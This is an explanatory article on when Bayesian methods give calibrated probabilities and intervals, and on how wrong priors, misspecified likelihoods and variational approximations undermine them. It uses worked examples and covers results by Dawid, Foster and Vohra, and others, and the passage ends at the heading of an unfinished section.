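# When Bayesian methods improve calibration, and how wrong priors, likelihoods and approximations undo it

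## What calibration is, and the three things a Bayesian model can get wrong

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Bayesian methods describe unknown quantities with probability distributions and average predictions over them. Many people expect these methods to be better calibrated than the alternatives, because predictions that account for uncertainty should be less overconfident than predictions that treat a best guess as fact. Whether they are better calibrated depends on the model, on how the analyst computes with it, and on which alternative method and kind of calibration are used in the comparison.

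### Measuring calibration

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions and uses only three numbers.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

This is a reliability table, and the forecaster is overconfident at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts: 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 15 = 10 points, or 0.10. For a classifier that picks one label per case, the gap is between its stated confidence and the share of labels it gets right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the ECE depends on the bins. Merging the three bins here into one gives an average forecast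 of 54 percent against an observed 52 percent, which lowers the ECE to 0.02 without changing any forecast.

The calibration slope, which needs no bins, is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities, log(p/(1−p)). A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The table above gives a slope of about 0.54. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model of coronary artery disease that researchers built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. Its slope was 0.63 on 4,888 new patients in Innsbruck. Overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its training data, is a common cause of low slopes. The slope measures only the spread of the predictions, so it can miss predictions that are too low overall. The 2024 guidance includes an ovarian cancer model with a slope of 0.93, close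 to ideal, in a group of women who had 23 percent more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, and another gives 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is exactly the sum of a calibration term and a term for how well the forecaster sorts unlike days into different bins. A third forecaster who gives 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry days is badly calibrated, yet scores 0.0625, much better than the forecaster who always gives 50 percent.

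The same happens in the table. Someone who gave 52 percent to all 100 events would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.250, while the overconfident forecaster scores 0.222. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, ranks them the same way. With its sign reversed so that lower is better, it averages 0.69 for the constant forecast and 0.66 for the overconfident one. The Brier and log scores are both proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

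The constant forecaster lacks a quality related to sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, whether or not it is calibrated. The usual advice, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) takes from Gneiting and colleagues, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

For quantities such as a temperature or a drug effect, people state intervals and check their coverage, which is the share of intervals built by the same rule that contain the true value. Coverage should equal the stated level, but a rule can easily meet this standard without using any information about the quantity. For example, a rule that returns the whole number line 80 percent of the time and an empty interval otherwise has exactly 80 percent coverage. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) also point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a model can have correct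 coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others.

### A coin, a posterior and two kinds of prediction

Take a bent coin whose chance of heads, θ, nobody knows. It lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution over θ that stands for what is known before the tosses, and a likelihood, the probability of the data for each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

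p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

In their coin example, Haußmann and colleagues use a Beta(2, 2) prior, which has a broad peak at one half. It pulls the posterior mean towards one half, as if the coin had already shown two heads and two tails. After 8 heads and 2 tails, the posterior is Beta(10, 4), with a mean of 10/14, or 0.71. A 95 percent credible interval, which contains 95 percent of the posterior probability, runs from 0.46 to 0.91.

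A plug-in prediction uses a single parameter estimate and ignores the uncertainty in it. The standard estimate is 8/10, so the plug-in chance of heads on the next toss is 80 percent. The posterior predictive averages the model's predictions over the whole posterior and gives 71 percent. The prior, rather than the averaging, accounts for the whole difference, since plugging in the posterior mean also gives 71 percent.

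Averaging starts to matter when a prediction involves several tosses. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* that the prediction for the next toss depends only on the posterior mean, while the prediction for a run of k tosses depends on every posterior moment up to the k-th. For four heads in a row, the estimate of 0.8 gives 41 percent, the posterior mean gives 26 percent, and the posterior predictive gives 30 percent. The last two differ because θ is uncertain but the same in all four tosses. The gap can be much larger. In Polson and Zantedeschi's example, four components share a failure probability that averages 0.1. If it is exactly 0.1, the chance that all four fail together is 1 in 10,000. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the chance is more than six times as large, but a plug-in prediction still gives 1 in 10,000.

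### Wrong prior, wrong likelihood, restricted family

*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) lists three assumptions behind the standard posterior: the prior is well specified, the likelihood is well specified, and there is enough computing power to compute the posterior exactly. Each of these assumptions can fail in the coin example.

**The prior.** A prior is misspecified when it differs from the distribution that true parameters come from. Suppose the coins come from a mint whose biases follow Beta(2, 2), but the analyst is nearly sure that all coins are fair and uses Beta(100, 100). After 8 heads in 10 tosses, she gives the next toss a 51 percent chance of heads, but among all the mint's coins with that record, the next toss lands heads 71 percent of the time. More data would correct her forecast slowly. If the coin keeps landing heads 80 percent of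 the time, her forecast is 75 percent after 1,000 tosses and 79 percent after 10,000. It would never reach 80 percent if her prior had given zero probability to values near 0.8. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) makes the general point that a posterior can concentrate only where the prior has support.

**The likelihood.** Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a likelihood misspecified when no parameter value reproduces the process that generated the data. Suppose a faulty logger records every toss twice, so the ten results are really five tosses, four of them heads. The analyst still treats all ten as independent, so her posterior is narrower than the correct one, Beta(6, 3). Collecting more tosses does not help, because the logger doubles those too. In large samples, her 95 percent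 intervals cover the true θ about 83 percent of the time. Her predictions also stay wrong. Even if she knows that θ is 0.7, she gives the two records of a single toss a 49 percent chance of both being heads, when the actual chance is 70 percent.

At least her posterior settles on the right θ. In general, Jewson explains, the posterior settles on the pseudo-true parameter, the value whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. He adds that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not.

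**The variational family.** For most models, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference approximates it with the closest distribution, again by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a restricted set called the variational family. A common choice, the mean-field approximation, treats all parameters as independent. The posterior for one coin can be computed exactly, so this example uses an artificial restriction to Beta distributions whose two numbers add up to 100, all of them narrow. The closest of these has a mean of about 0.73 and a 95 percent interval from 0.64 to 0.81. Although the prior and likelihood are both correct, that interval contains the true θ only a little over half the time among the mint's coins with 8 heads in 10.

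### Three averages

Claims that a model is calibrated, or that its intervals cover the true value 95 percent of the time, describe averages, and people who disagree about Bayesian calibration are often averaging over different things.

One average runs over parameters drawn from the prior, with fresh data for each. Here exact Bayesian intervals are right by construction, provided that the prior and likelihood are right. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, have a short proof. Drawing a parameter from the prior and then data from the likelihood gives the same pairs, in the same proportions, as drawing the data first and then a parameter from the posterior. Seen in that order, every 80 percent credible interval holds its parameter with 80 percent probability. (Dawid's theorem of 1982 is a related guarantee for sequences of forecasts, and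 it too is relative to the forecaster's own model.)

In classical statistics, coverage is averaged over repeated data sets at one fixed parameter value, and it should be correct whatever that value is. Harris and Breheny's example is a single measurement of θ with normal error of standard deviation 1, and a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 80 percent credible interval covers θ about 93 percent of the time if θ is 0, 79 percent if θ is 1, and 43 percent if θ is 2. Coverage averages exactly 80 percent over the prior, but that is little help to someone who cares about the case where θ is 2.

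The classical interval, the measurement plus or minus 1.28, covers θ 80 percent of the time at every value of θ. But if parameters really do come from that prior, the interval contains θ only about 38 percent of the time when the measurement is 3. A measurement that high is usually a moderate θ plus a large positive error, and the classical interval doesn't correct for this.

The remaining average is over future cases, with the trained model held fixed. A reliability table or an ECE on a test set measures calibration in this sense. (Haußmann and colleagues' definition of predictive coverage also averages over training sets, so it describes a training procedure more than any single model it produces.) In the mint example, the Bayesian forecast of 71 percent is right on average across coins with 8 heads in 10, a record that a fair coin produces 4 percent of the time. If this particular coin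 is fair and the analyst stops updating, the forecast will be too high on every later toss. Conversely, a thoroughly wrong model can pass a test of calibration on future cases, as the constant base-rate forecast does.

### Which frequentist method?

Bayesian methods improve most easily on plug-in predictions. For five measurements from a normal distribution, the plug-in 95 percent interval for a sixth is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations, but it covers the sixth only about 85 percent of the time. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) puts the typical coverage error of plug-in intervals at order 1/n for n observations, so doubling the data roughly halves it. In some problems the error never goes away. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) covers one of these, predicting how many more units will fail in a batch already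 under observation.

In 1935 Fisher derived a frequentist interval for this problem that does better than the plug-in interval. It rests on a pivotal quantity, a combination of the data and the future value whose distribution involves no unknown parameters. With five measurements the multiplier becomes 3.04 instead of 1.96, and coverage is exactly 95 percent. A Bayesian who uses the standard reference prior for a normal distribution gets the identical interval, so the Bayesian method is much better than the plug-in here but no better than Fisher's. For problems with no exact pivotal quantity, Tian and colleagues describe a bootstrap correction that simulates data from the fitted model, measures how far the plug-in limits miss, and adjusts them, with an error of order 1/n².

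Penalised regression is another strong alternative. Ridge and lasso regression penalise large coefficients, which counteracts overfitting and the extreme predictions it causes. The ridge penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the coefficients and the lasso penalty to a Laplace prior, so a penalised estimate already has much of the benefit of a prior and lacks only the averaging over the posterior. Van Calster and colleagues cautioned in a 2019 paper that penalisation may not fully solve these problems in small data sets.

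For neural networks, the usual alternatives to Bayesian methods are deep ensembles and recalibrated classifiers. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions without an explicit posterior. Recalibration corrects a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by one number fitted on held-out data. Logistic recalibration, which is close to what machine learning calls Platt scaling, fits an intercept and a slope. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian cancer model, every strictly proper score improved, but some improvement was to be expected because they fitted and scored the correction on the same 894 women. Another alternative is conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out cases.

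A Bayesian method can have worse coverage than a strong frequentist one. Meta-analysis pools several studies of one treatment, and a prediction interval gives the range for the effect in a new study. The commonly used plug-in interval ignores uncertainty about how much the true effects vary between studies, and its coverage can fall substantially below the stated level, according to *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026). Bayesian intervals can include that uncertainty, but *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) tested 11 reference priors in simulations and found that none covered well with fewer than 10 studies and six undercovered seriously. A frequentist method by Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, which also includes the uncertainty about between-study variation,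 substantially improved coverage in small samples. Most analysts who use these reference priors do not believe that real treatment effects were drawn from them, which weakens a possible Bayesian objection that coverage should be averaged over the prior instead of judged at fixed parameters.

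## What is proved when the prior and the likelihood are both right

In symbols, the proof that credible intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior takes two lines. Let C(x) be a 95 percent credible interval computed from data x, so that P(θ ∈ C(x) | x) = 0.95 for every x. Draw θ from the prior and then data X from the likelihood. The interval contains θ with probability

P(θ ∈ C(X)) = ∫ P(θ ∈ C(x) | x) p(x) dx

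= ∫ 0.95 p(x) dx = 0.95.

The proof does not depend on the sample size or the shape of the prior. Because every x contributes exactly 0.95, coverage is also 95 percent within any group of data sets chosen using only the data, such as those with the largest measurements. It need not be 95 percent within a group chosen using θ, as in Harris and Breheny's example. The same proof works with a future observation in place of θ, so posterior predictive intervals and probabilities are calibrated in the same sense. Simulation-based calibration, a test for errors in Bayesian software, relies on this identity.

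The theorem requires an exact posterior and a proper prior. It does not cover how other methods compare, and how much a plug-in prediction loses depends on the model.

### Five observations from a normal distribution

In the earlier example of five normal measurements, the plug-in interval x̄ ± 1.96s has only 85 percent coverage because it ignores the error in the sample mean x̄ and uses the sample standard deviation s (with divisor 4) in place of the true one, σ. The sixth measurement varies around the true mean with variance σ², and x̄ varies around it with variance σ²/5, so their difference has variance 1.2σ². The interval x̄ ± 1.96σ allows only for the variance σ², so it covers the sixth measurement 92.6 percent of the time.

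Replacing σ with s reduces coverage more. In 9 percent of samples, s is less than half of σ, which makes the interval much too narrow.

| Interval for the sixth measurement | Half-width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| σ known, error in x̄ ignored | 1.96σ | 92.6% |
| σ known, flat prior on the mean | 2.15σ | 95% |
| σ unknown, both estimates plugged in | 1.96s | 85.2% |
| σ unknown, allowing only for error in x̄ | 2.15s | 87.8% |
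| σ unknown, prior 1/σ² | 2.52s | 91.7% |
| σ unknown, prior 1/σ | 3.04s | 95% |

The last row gives the interval that Fisher and the Bayesian share for the sixth measurement, y. In both analyses, (y − x̄)/(s√1.2) follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The frequentist gets this result by holding the true mean and σ fixed and letting the samples vary. The Bayesian gets it by using the prior 1/σ, holding x̄ and s fixed, and treating the mean, σ and y as uncertain. The interval therefore covers y exactly 95 percent of the time at every value of the mean and σ, which is a stronger guarantee than 95 percent coverage on average over a prior. It is also 55 percent wider than the plug-in interval. With 50 measurements the plug-in interval covers 94.2 percent of the time, so its coverage has little room to improve.

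The choice of prior matters here, even between two that look uninformative. Jeffreys's general rule, a standard recipe for such priors, gives 1/σ² for this model, and the resulting interval has only 91.7 percent coverage, whatever the mean and σ. The two-line proof does not apply to 1/σ or 1/σ², because both have infinite total weight and so are not probability distributions.

A symmetry called right-invariance singles out the prior 1/σ. Each pair (μ, σ) can stand for an operation on a number, "multiply by σ, then add μ". Right-invariance means that if one fixed operation is performed before every operation in a set, the prior gives the new set the same weight as the old one. (The prior 1/σ² is left-invariant, which means the weight stays the same when the fixed operation comes afterwards.) More generally, if a group of such operations can carry any parameter value to any other in exactly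 one way, the right-invariant prior gives exact frequentist coverage, provided that the regions shift and stretch along with the data. Many models with unknown location and scale qualify. The bent coin does not, because it has so few possible results that no ordinary interval for θ can have exactly 95 percent coverage at every θ.

A result John Aitchison published in 1975 applies to the whole predictive density, not just the coverage of one interval. If parameters come from the prior and data from the likelihood, no predictive density has a better expected log score than the posterior predictive. Any other density's expected score is lower by its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive, which is never negative. In the normal example with the prior 1/σ, the Bayesian predictive density is a t density, and its expected log score is better than the plug-in's at every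 mean and σ. With five measurements, the expected divergence from the true density is 0.56 for the plug-in and 0.22 for the t density. The t density therefore gives the next measurement about 41 percent more probability density, in the geometric mean.

### Forecasts one day at a time

A weather forecaster faces a single sequence of days that depend on one another, not a new draw from the prior each day, and she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid (1982) proved a calibration theorem for this setting in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*.

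Dawid's forecaster has a joint distribution Π over everything he could ever observe. Each day he states the probability of rain tomorrow, conditional on all he knows so far, including every past outcome. A critic chooses a test set of days. She can use any rule, including one that depends on the forecast itself, as long as she decides before each day's outcome is known whether to include that day. Dawid calls such a selection admissible. Among the selected days up to day k, let p_k be the share on which it rained and π_k the average forecast. The theorem is that, with Π-probability one, p_k − π_k tends to zero if the number of selected days grows without limit.

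If the critic selects the days with a forecast close to 30 percent, the theorem gives calibration in the usual sense. She could also select only Mondays, or only days that follow a storm. She may not see a day's outcome before deciding whether to select it, since she could then select only dry days and make p_k zero. Dawid applies the same theorem to intervals. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent credible interval for each day's maximum temperature expects 75 percent of the intervals to contain the actual maximum.

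The proof uses the fact that, given the past, the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) has mean zero under Π, however strongly the days depend on one another. Dividing the error on the nth selected day by n and adding the results gives a sum whose variance never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. The sum therefore converges, which forces the unweighted average of the errors to zero. The gap between p_k and π_k shrinks almost as fast as it would for independent coin tosses.

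"With Π-probability one" means that the forecaster is certain of it, though he could be wrong. Dawid shows that he will be right if the data come from a distribution in his model, his prior covers all the parameter values and some regularity conditions hold. This is because his forecasts then approach the true probabilities.

His example is a forecaster who treats days as independent, with the same unknown chance of rain, and uses a uniform prior for that chance. After r wet days out of n, he gives tomorrow a probability of rain of

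(r + 1)/(n + 2).

If the share of wet days converges to a limit, the forecaster's probabilities converge to the same limit, and he is calibrated. But the share converges in almost any process, including many in which the days are not independent. Suppose the weather follows a Markov chain in which it rains with probability 0.8 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry day. In the long run half of all days are wet, his forecasts approach 50 percent, and the reliability table looks perfect. A critic who checks only the days after a wet day will find rain on 80 percent of them. The forecaster's prior gives such sequences probability zero, so he was certain that his forecasts would be calibrated on those days too. The error also makes his forecasts less accurate, with a Brier score that approaches 0.25, compared with 0.16 for someone who knew the chain.

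### Certain of being calibrated

Dawid thought his theorem was damaging to Bayesian theory. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and on 80 of the first 100 days the temperature is higher. Under his own distribution, a result at least that high had a chance of less than one in a billion. Anyone else would conclude that his medians are too low. But each new median is by definition the value he thinks the temperature has a 50 percent chance of exceeding, given everything that has happened, including those 80 days, so he has to attribute the record to bad luck. If he adjusts his next median because of the record, he is incoherent, meaning that his probabilities no longer fit together as a single distribution.

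This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule, that anything that could really happen should get a probability above zero, because miscalibration happens all the time. Dawid suggested that forecasters treat their own distributions like statistical software, using them while they work and changing them when the record clearly contradicts them. He admitted that this is incoherent, resembles classical hypothesis testing, and is not guaranteed to improve calibration. He saw no difficulty in treating actual software this way, since nobody regards it as infallible.

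Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the lesson drawn from it. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, he wrote that coherence is only internal consistency. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. To have a full distribution Π, a forecaster would need to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory and decide in advance how to respond to each, which no human can do. On this view, a forecaster who changes his forecasts after a bad record is repairing a distribution that he had never completely worked out. This seems a fair description of what statisticians do when they revise a model.

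*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on correcting miscalibrated probabilities with a calibration curve. Trouble arises if one curve has to correct every probability a person holds. If exactly one of five equally likely outcomes must happen, the curve has to leave each probability at 1/5, or they would no longer add up to one. It must then leave the probability of any two together at 2/5, and of any three at 3/5. The same argument works for every fraction, so the only curve that always satisfies the rules of probability is the one that changes nothing. The argument doesn't apply to a correction fitted to one kind of event.

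#### When the outcomes come too late

The theorem depends on feedback, meaning that the forecaster learns the outcomes along the way. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered a forecaster who gets no feedback and regards the events as exchangeable, so that his probabilities do not depend on their order. He expects to be well calibrated if and only if he regards the events as independent.

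For example, suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior on θ, a bent coin's chance of heads, and must predict 100 tosses in advance. He gives heads 50 percent on every toss. Each forecast is coherent, but the tosses all share the same unknown θ, and the proportion of heads will be close to θ. Under his prior, the chance of between 45 and 55 heads is only 11 percent. If he saw each toss before predicting the next, his forecasts would move towards θ and he would expect to be calibrated in the long run. The forecasts made in advance are also calibrated when averaged over many coins, which follows from the two-line proof. A poor reliability table from one batch of cases with a shared unknown is therefore weak evidence against a Bayesian model, and how weak depends on how much the cases have in common.

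#### No prior is safe on every sequence

Dawid ended by asking whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated whatever happened, which he thought doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any forecaster, we can define the chance of rain as a function of his forecast. If he forecasts 50 percent or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than his forecast, and if he forecasts more, it is lower than his forecast. On days with a forecast of 30 percent, it will rain 80 percent of the time. No forecast equals the chance of rain that it produces, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value that he uses repeatedly. The function must be discontinuous, because a continuous function from the unit interval to itself always has a point where the output equals the input.

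Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, gives a simpler adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. He then shows that such failures are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding blocks of snowy and snowless days to an endless sequence, the second can ruin the forecaster's calibration, whatever the first does, by acting like the adversary for long enough on each turn. The sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligible, even though a Bayesian forecaster gives that set probability one.

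#### Is this arrogance?

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that long-run calibration with feedback is useless as a standard for choosing between coherent opinions. Two coherent forecasters who disagree about the weather every day will each expect to be calibrated, so their expectations give no reason to prefer either forecaster.

Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) is harsher, arguing that a theory of rationality should not require people to be certain that they will reach the truth. That certainty is closely related to certainty about calibration. Suppose a Bayesian sees the digits of an endless binary string one at a time and must judge whether they encode a rational number. She is certain in advance that her probabilities will converge on the right answer, but if she is open-minded (in a technical sense that Belot defines), they fail to do so for all but a meagre set of strings.

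One possible reply is that whether a set is meagre is a poor guide to what anyone should believe. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that the sequences in which heads have a long-run frequency of one half also form a meagre set, so a rule against being certain of meagre sets would forbid ordinary beliefs about a fair coin. They think this defeats only a bad version of the argument. In the better version, a rational person is *allowed* to doubt that she will reach the truth, and standard Bayesian theory forbids that doubt.

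Other replies change the theory so that doubt becomes possible. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, drops countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Nielsen and Stewart extend his approach. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest probabilities these philosophers propose can converge to certainty in something false, which is a serious drawback. Weatherson prefers imprecise probabilities, such as 20 to 40 percent, and argues in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* that Belot's objection does not apply straightforwardly to them. But imprecise probabilities do not remove the certainty that bothered Dawid. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) extends his theorem to forecasters who state probability intervals, and they too are almost sure of their own calibration.

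For statistics, the most useful replies limit the objection to certain problems. Zaffora Blando argues in *Pride and Probability* that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of questions, but that every sufficiently complex class contains some questions for which it is not. Even on Belot's account, estimating the bias of a coin is an easy case. Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the objection largely goes away if convergence is understood as learning from a large but finite number of observations. Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician.

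All sides accept that the certainty of calibration in Dawid's theorem is relative to the forecaster's own distribution. It is not evidence that the distribution is right, so a user of the forecasts has to check their track record.

### Calibration without a model

A good calibration record is weaker evidence of a forecaster's knowledge than it looks. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without a model, a prior or any knowledge of the subject. Their method has to choose its forecasts partly at random. Their later survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), includes a short proof.

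A forecaster plays a game against nature for a fixed number of days. Each day he states a probability of rain, chosen from 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. His loss is the calibration term of the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency of rain on the days he stated it. If he knew nature's strategy in advance, including how it randomises, he could work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over enough days, his expected loss would be at most 1/k. By the minimax theorem, he can do equally well without knowing nature's strategy, provided that he may randomise. A large enough k makes this bound as small as he likes.

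This does not contradict Oakes, whose adversary must know the forecast before choosing the weather. In Foster and Vohra's game, the adversary may know the forecaster's method and all his past forecasts, but not today's random draw. If the method chooses randomly between 49 and 51 percent, the adversary cannot reliably make it snow after the first forecast and stay dry after the second. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) says that some of these results need very little randomness, and that randomly rounding a forecast to one of a few nearby values can be enough.

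Stricter tests alone will not catch every ignorant forecaster. The critic in Dawid's example caught the forecaster with one selection rule, which was to look only at days after rain. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra in which one randomised method passes every rule on any countable list, including every rule that a computer could carry out. Sandroni proved something broader in 2003. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95 percent chance of passing, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

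So good calibration alone cannot show that a model is true, or even that the forecasts came from a model. Clearly failing a calibration test is still evidence against a model, because a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would rarely fail. How much a pass counts in a model's favor depends on how the forecasts were made. Foster and Vohra's method needs feedback after every forecast and adjusts itself to do well on the test. A regression model fitted once and then applied to new patients does neither, so good calibration is stronger evidence for the model in that case, though it may still reflect only a correct base rate.

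Such gaming may also have practical limits. Fortnow and Vohra found a test that runs quickly, but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method could do efficiently on ordinary computers. Comparing forecasters also helps. Feinberg and Stewart's test checks whether each forecaster remains calibrated on the days when a rival makes a particular forecast, and an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing it. In the Markov chain example, a rival who knew the chain would say 80 percent after every wet day, and the constant 50 percent forecast would fail on those days.

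Calibration is still valuable to someone who has to act on the forecasts. Foster and Hart (2025) show in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's calibration error vanishes under the Brier score, it vanishes under every bounded proper score (this excludes the log score, which is unbounded). Each decision problem defines a bounded proper score, based on what a person loses by choosing the action that looks best under the forecast. The calibration error under that score equals her regret, meaning how much better she could have done by choosing the best single action in hindsight for each forecast value. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave her with almost no regret. She could still do much better with forecasts that distinguish between more kinds of days, and that part of the score does depend on the model.

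## What is proved when the prior is wrong

A wrong prior can give credible intervals poor coverage in small samples, even when the likelihood is right. More data usually fixes this in models with a few parameters, but it may not in models with very many parameters, even with a million observations.

### One unknown mean

An analyst measures an unknown mean θ n times, each time with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Her prior for θ is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the measurements average x̄, her 95 percent credible interval is

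n x̄/(n + 1) ± 1.96/√(n + 1).

Now fix θ and repeat the measurements many times. On average the prior pulls the centre of the interval towards 0 by θ/(n + 1), and the centre varies with standard deviation √n/(n + 1). The interval therefore covers θ with probability

Φ(θ/√n + c) − Φ(θ/√n − c), with c = 1.96√(1 + 1/n),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| True θ | Coverage, 4 measurements | Coverage, 100 measurements |
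|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 88.3% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 75.5% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 91.0% |

If θ really comes from N(0, 1), coverage averages exactly 95 percent for any n, by the two-line proof. In large samples, the coverage error at a fixed θ is about 11.5 × (1 − θ²)/n percentage points. This error halves when n doubles, but no sample size makes it small for every θ.

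A prior that is too narrow harms coverage more than one that is too wide. Suppose the analyst keeps her N(0, 1) prior and takes four measurements. If the true means have a standard deviation of 3, her intervals cover 77.6 percent of them on average. If it is 0.5, they cover 96.6 percent.

A wrong prior harms predictions less than parameter estimates, because the noise in the next measurement is large compared with the error in the estimate of θ. With four measurements and a true mean of 3, her 95 percent predictive interval covers the next measurement 91.9 percent of the time. The plug-in interval x̄ ± 1.96 covers it 92.0 percent of the time, so this prior has removed the whole benefit of averaging over the posterior.

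When the prior is only a convenience, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, recommend intervals that have their stated coverage at every parameter value. Such intervals also have that coverage on average, whatever distribution the parameters come from. Here the classical interval x̄ ± 1.96/√n has this property, and with four measurements it is 12 percent wider than the Bayesian one. The classical interval can still be badly off for particular data sets, as in the earlier example of a single measurement of 3.

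### Why the prior usually fades

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how the influence of the prior disappears. Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, prove it for independent observations from one distribution, under these conditions:

- The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, and different parameter values give different distributions.
- The likelihood is regular. It varies smoothly with the parameter, and the Fisher information I, which measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter, is continuous and invertible.
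- The true value lies inside the parameter space, not on its edge, and the prior density is bounded, and positive and continuous near the truth.
- If the parameter space is unbounded, some test can reliably distinguish the truth from distant values.

The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with variance I⁻¹/n. The two distributions converge in total variation, which means the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set shrinks to zero.

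The prior's influence fades as the number of measurements n grows, because the likelihood is negligible except within a few multiples of 1/√n of the truth. Over a short enough range, a continuous prior density is almost constant, and a constant cancels in Bayes' rule. It can take a lot of data to make the range that short. In the normal example with θ = 3 and 100 measurements, the range is roughly 2.8 to 3.2, and the prior density at one end is still 3.3 times the density at the other. With 10,000 measurements, the ratio is 1.13.

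Over repeated data sets, θ̂ varies around the true θ with variance I⁻¹/n. The posterior for θ from any one data set is centred on θ̂ and has the same variance. Credible and confidence intervals are therefore both close to θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which contains θ whenever θ̂ is within 1.96 standard errors of θ.

This works for the usual intervals between posterior quantiles. Szabó and van der Vaart warn that not every set with 95 percent posterior probability has 95 percent coverage. For example, if an analyst always cut a tiny gap around zero out of her interval and widened the ends to keep the posterior probability at 95 percent, the resulting set would never cover a true value of zero.

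*Bayesian calibration*, teaching material from the University of British Columbia, illustrates the theorem with a simulation. The true success probabilities of a series of launches are uniform between 0 and 1, but the analyst's prior is a bell curve around 20 percent. Her 90 percent intervals are overconfident after 10 launches, but the overconfidence fades quickly as the number of launches rises to 100 and 1,000.

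As with the bent coin, more data cannot help if the prior puts no probability near the true value. Suppose the analyst is certain that θ lies between −2 and 2 and truncates her normal prior to that range, but θ is 3. Her intervals for θ never contain 3. After 100 measurements, almost all her posterior probability is within about 0.03 of 2, so the data have made her more certain of a wrong value. Her 95 percent predictive intervals cover only about 83 percent of new measurements, however much data she collects.

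### When there are too many parameters

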